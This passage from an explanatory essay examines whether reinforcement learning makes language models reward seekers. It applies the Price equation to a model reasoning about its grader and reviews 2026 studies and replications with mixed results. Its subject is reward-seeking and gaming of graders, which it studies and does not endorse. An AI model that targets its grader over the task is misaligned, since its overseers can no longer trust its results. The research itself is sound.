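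Selection offers a more precise way to think about such changes than counting. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the change in a trait's average frequency due to selection as

change = Cov(w, z)/average w

where z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is how strongly selection favours that attempt. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 14 of them, while it succeeds in 40 of the other 80. If training reinforces only successes, the trait's share rises from 20% to 14/54, or about 26%. If both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 20%. When policies earn equal reward, selection of this kind therefore leaves their starting frequencies unchanged, however many possible goals lie behind each one.

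*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated positively with quality still became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change. The equation closely matched these results.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

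Suppose each type of task provides 100 updates, and each update multiplies the odds of a helpful habit by 1.01. The odds of a habit that helps with only one type grow by a factor of about 2.7. With ten types, the odds of a habit that helps with all of them grow by a factor of about 21,000, so it can overtake the specialised habits even if it starts out a thousand times rarer. This result follows from the assumptions, but only experiments can show whether thinking about the grader does help across so many tasks.

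The experimental evidence is mixed. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) repeated the test by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and found that salient features of the training environments influenced the agents' behaviour in new ones. OpenAI has reported that rewarding beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly. The outcome appears to vary with the model and the training, so the o3 results are a reason to run the same test on other models, but they don't measure how much those models seek reward.
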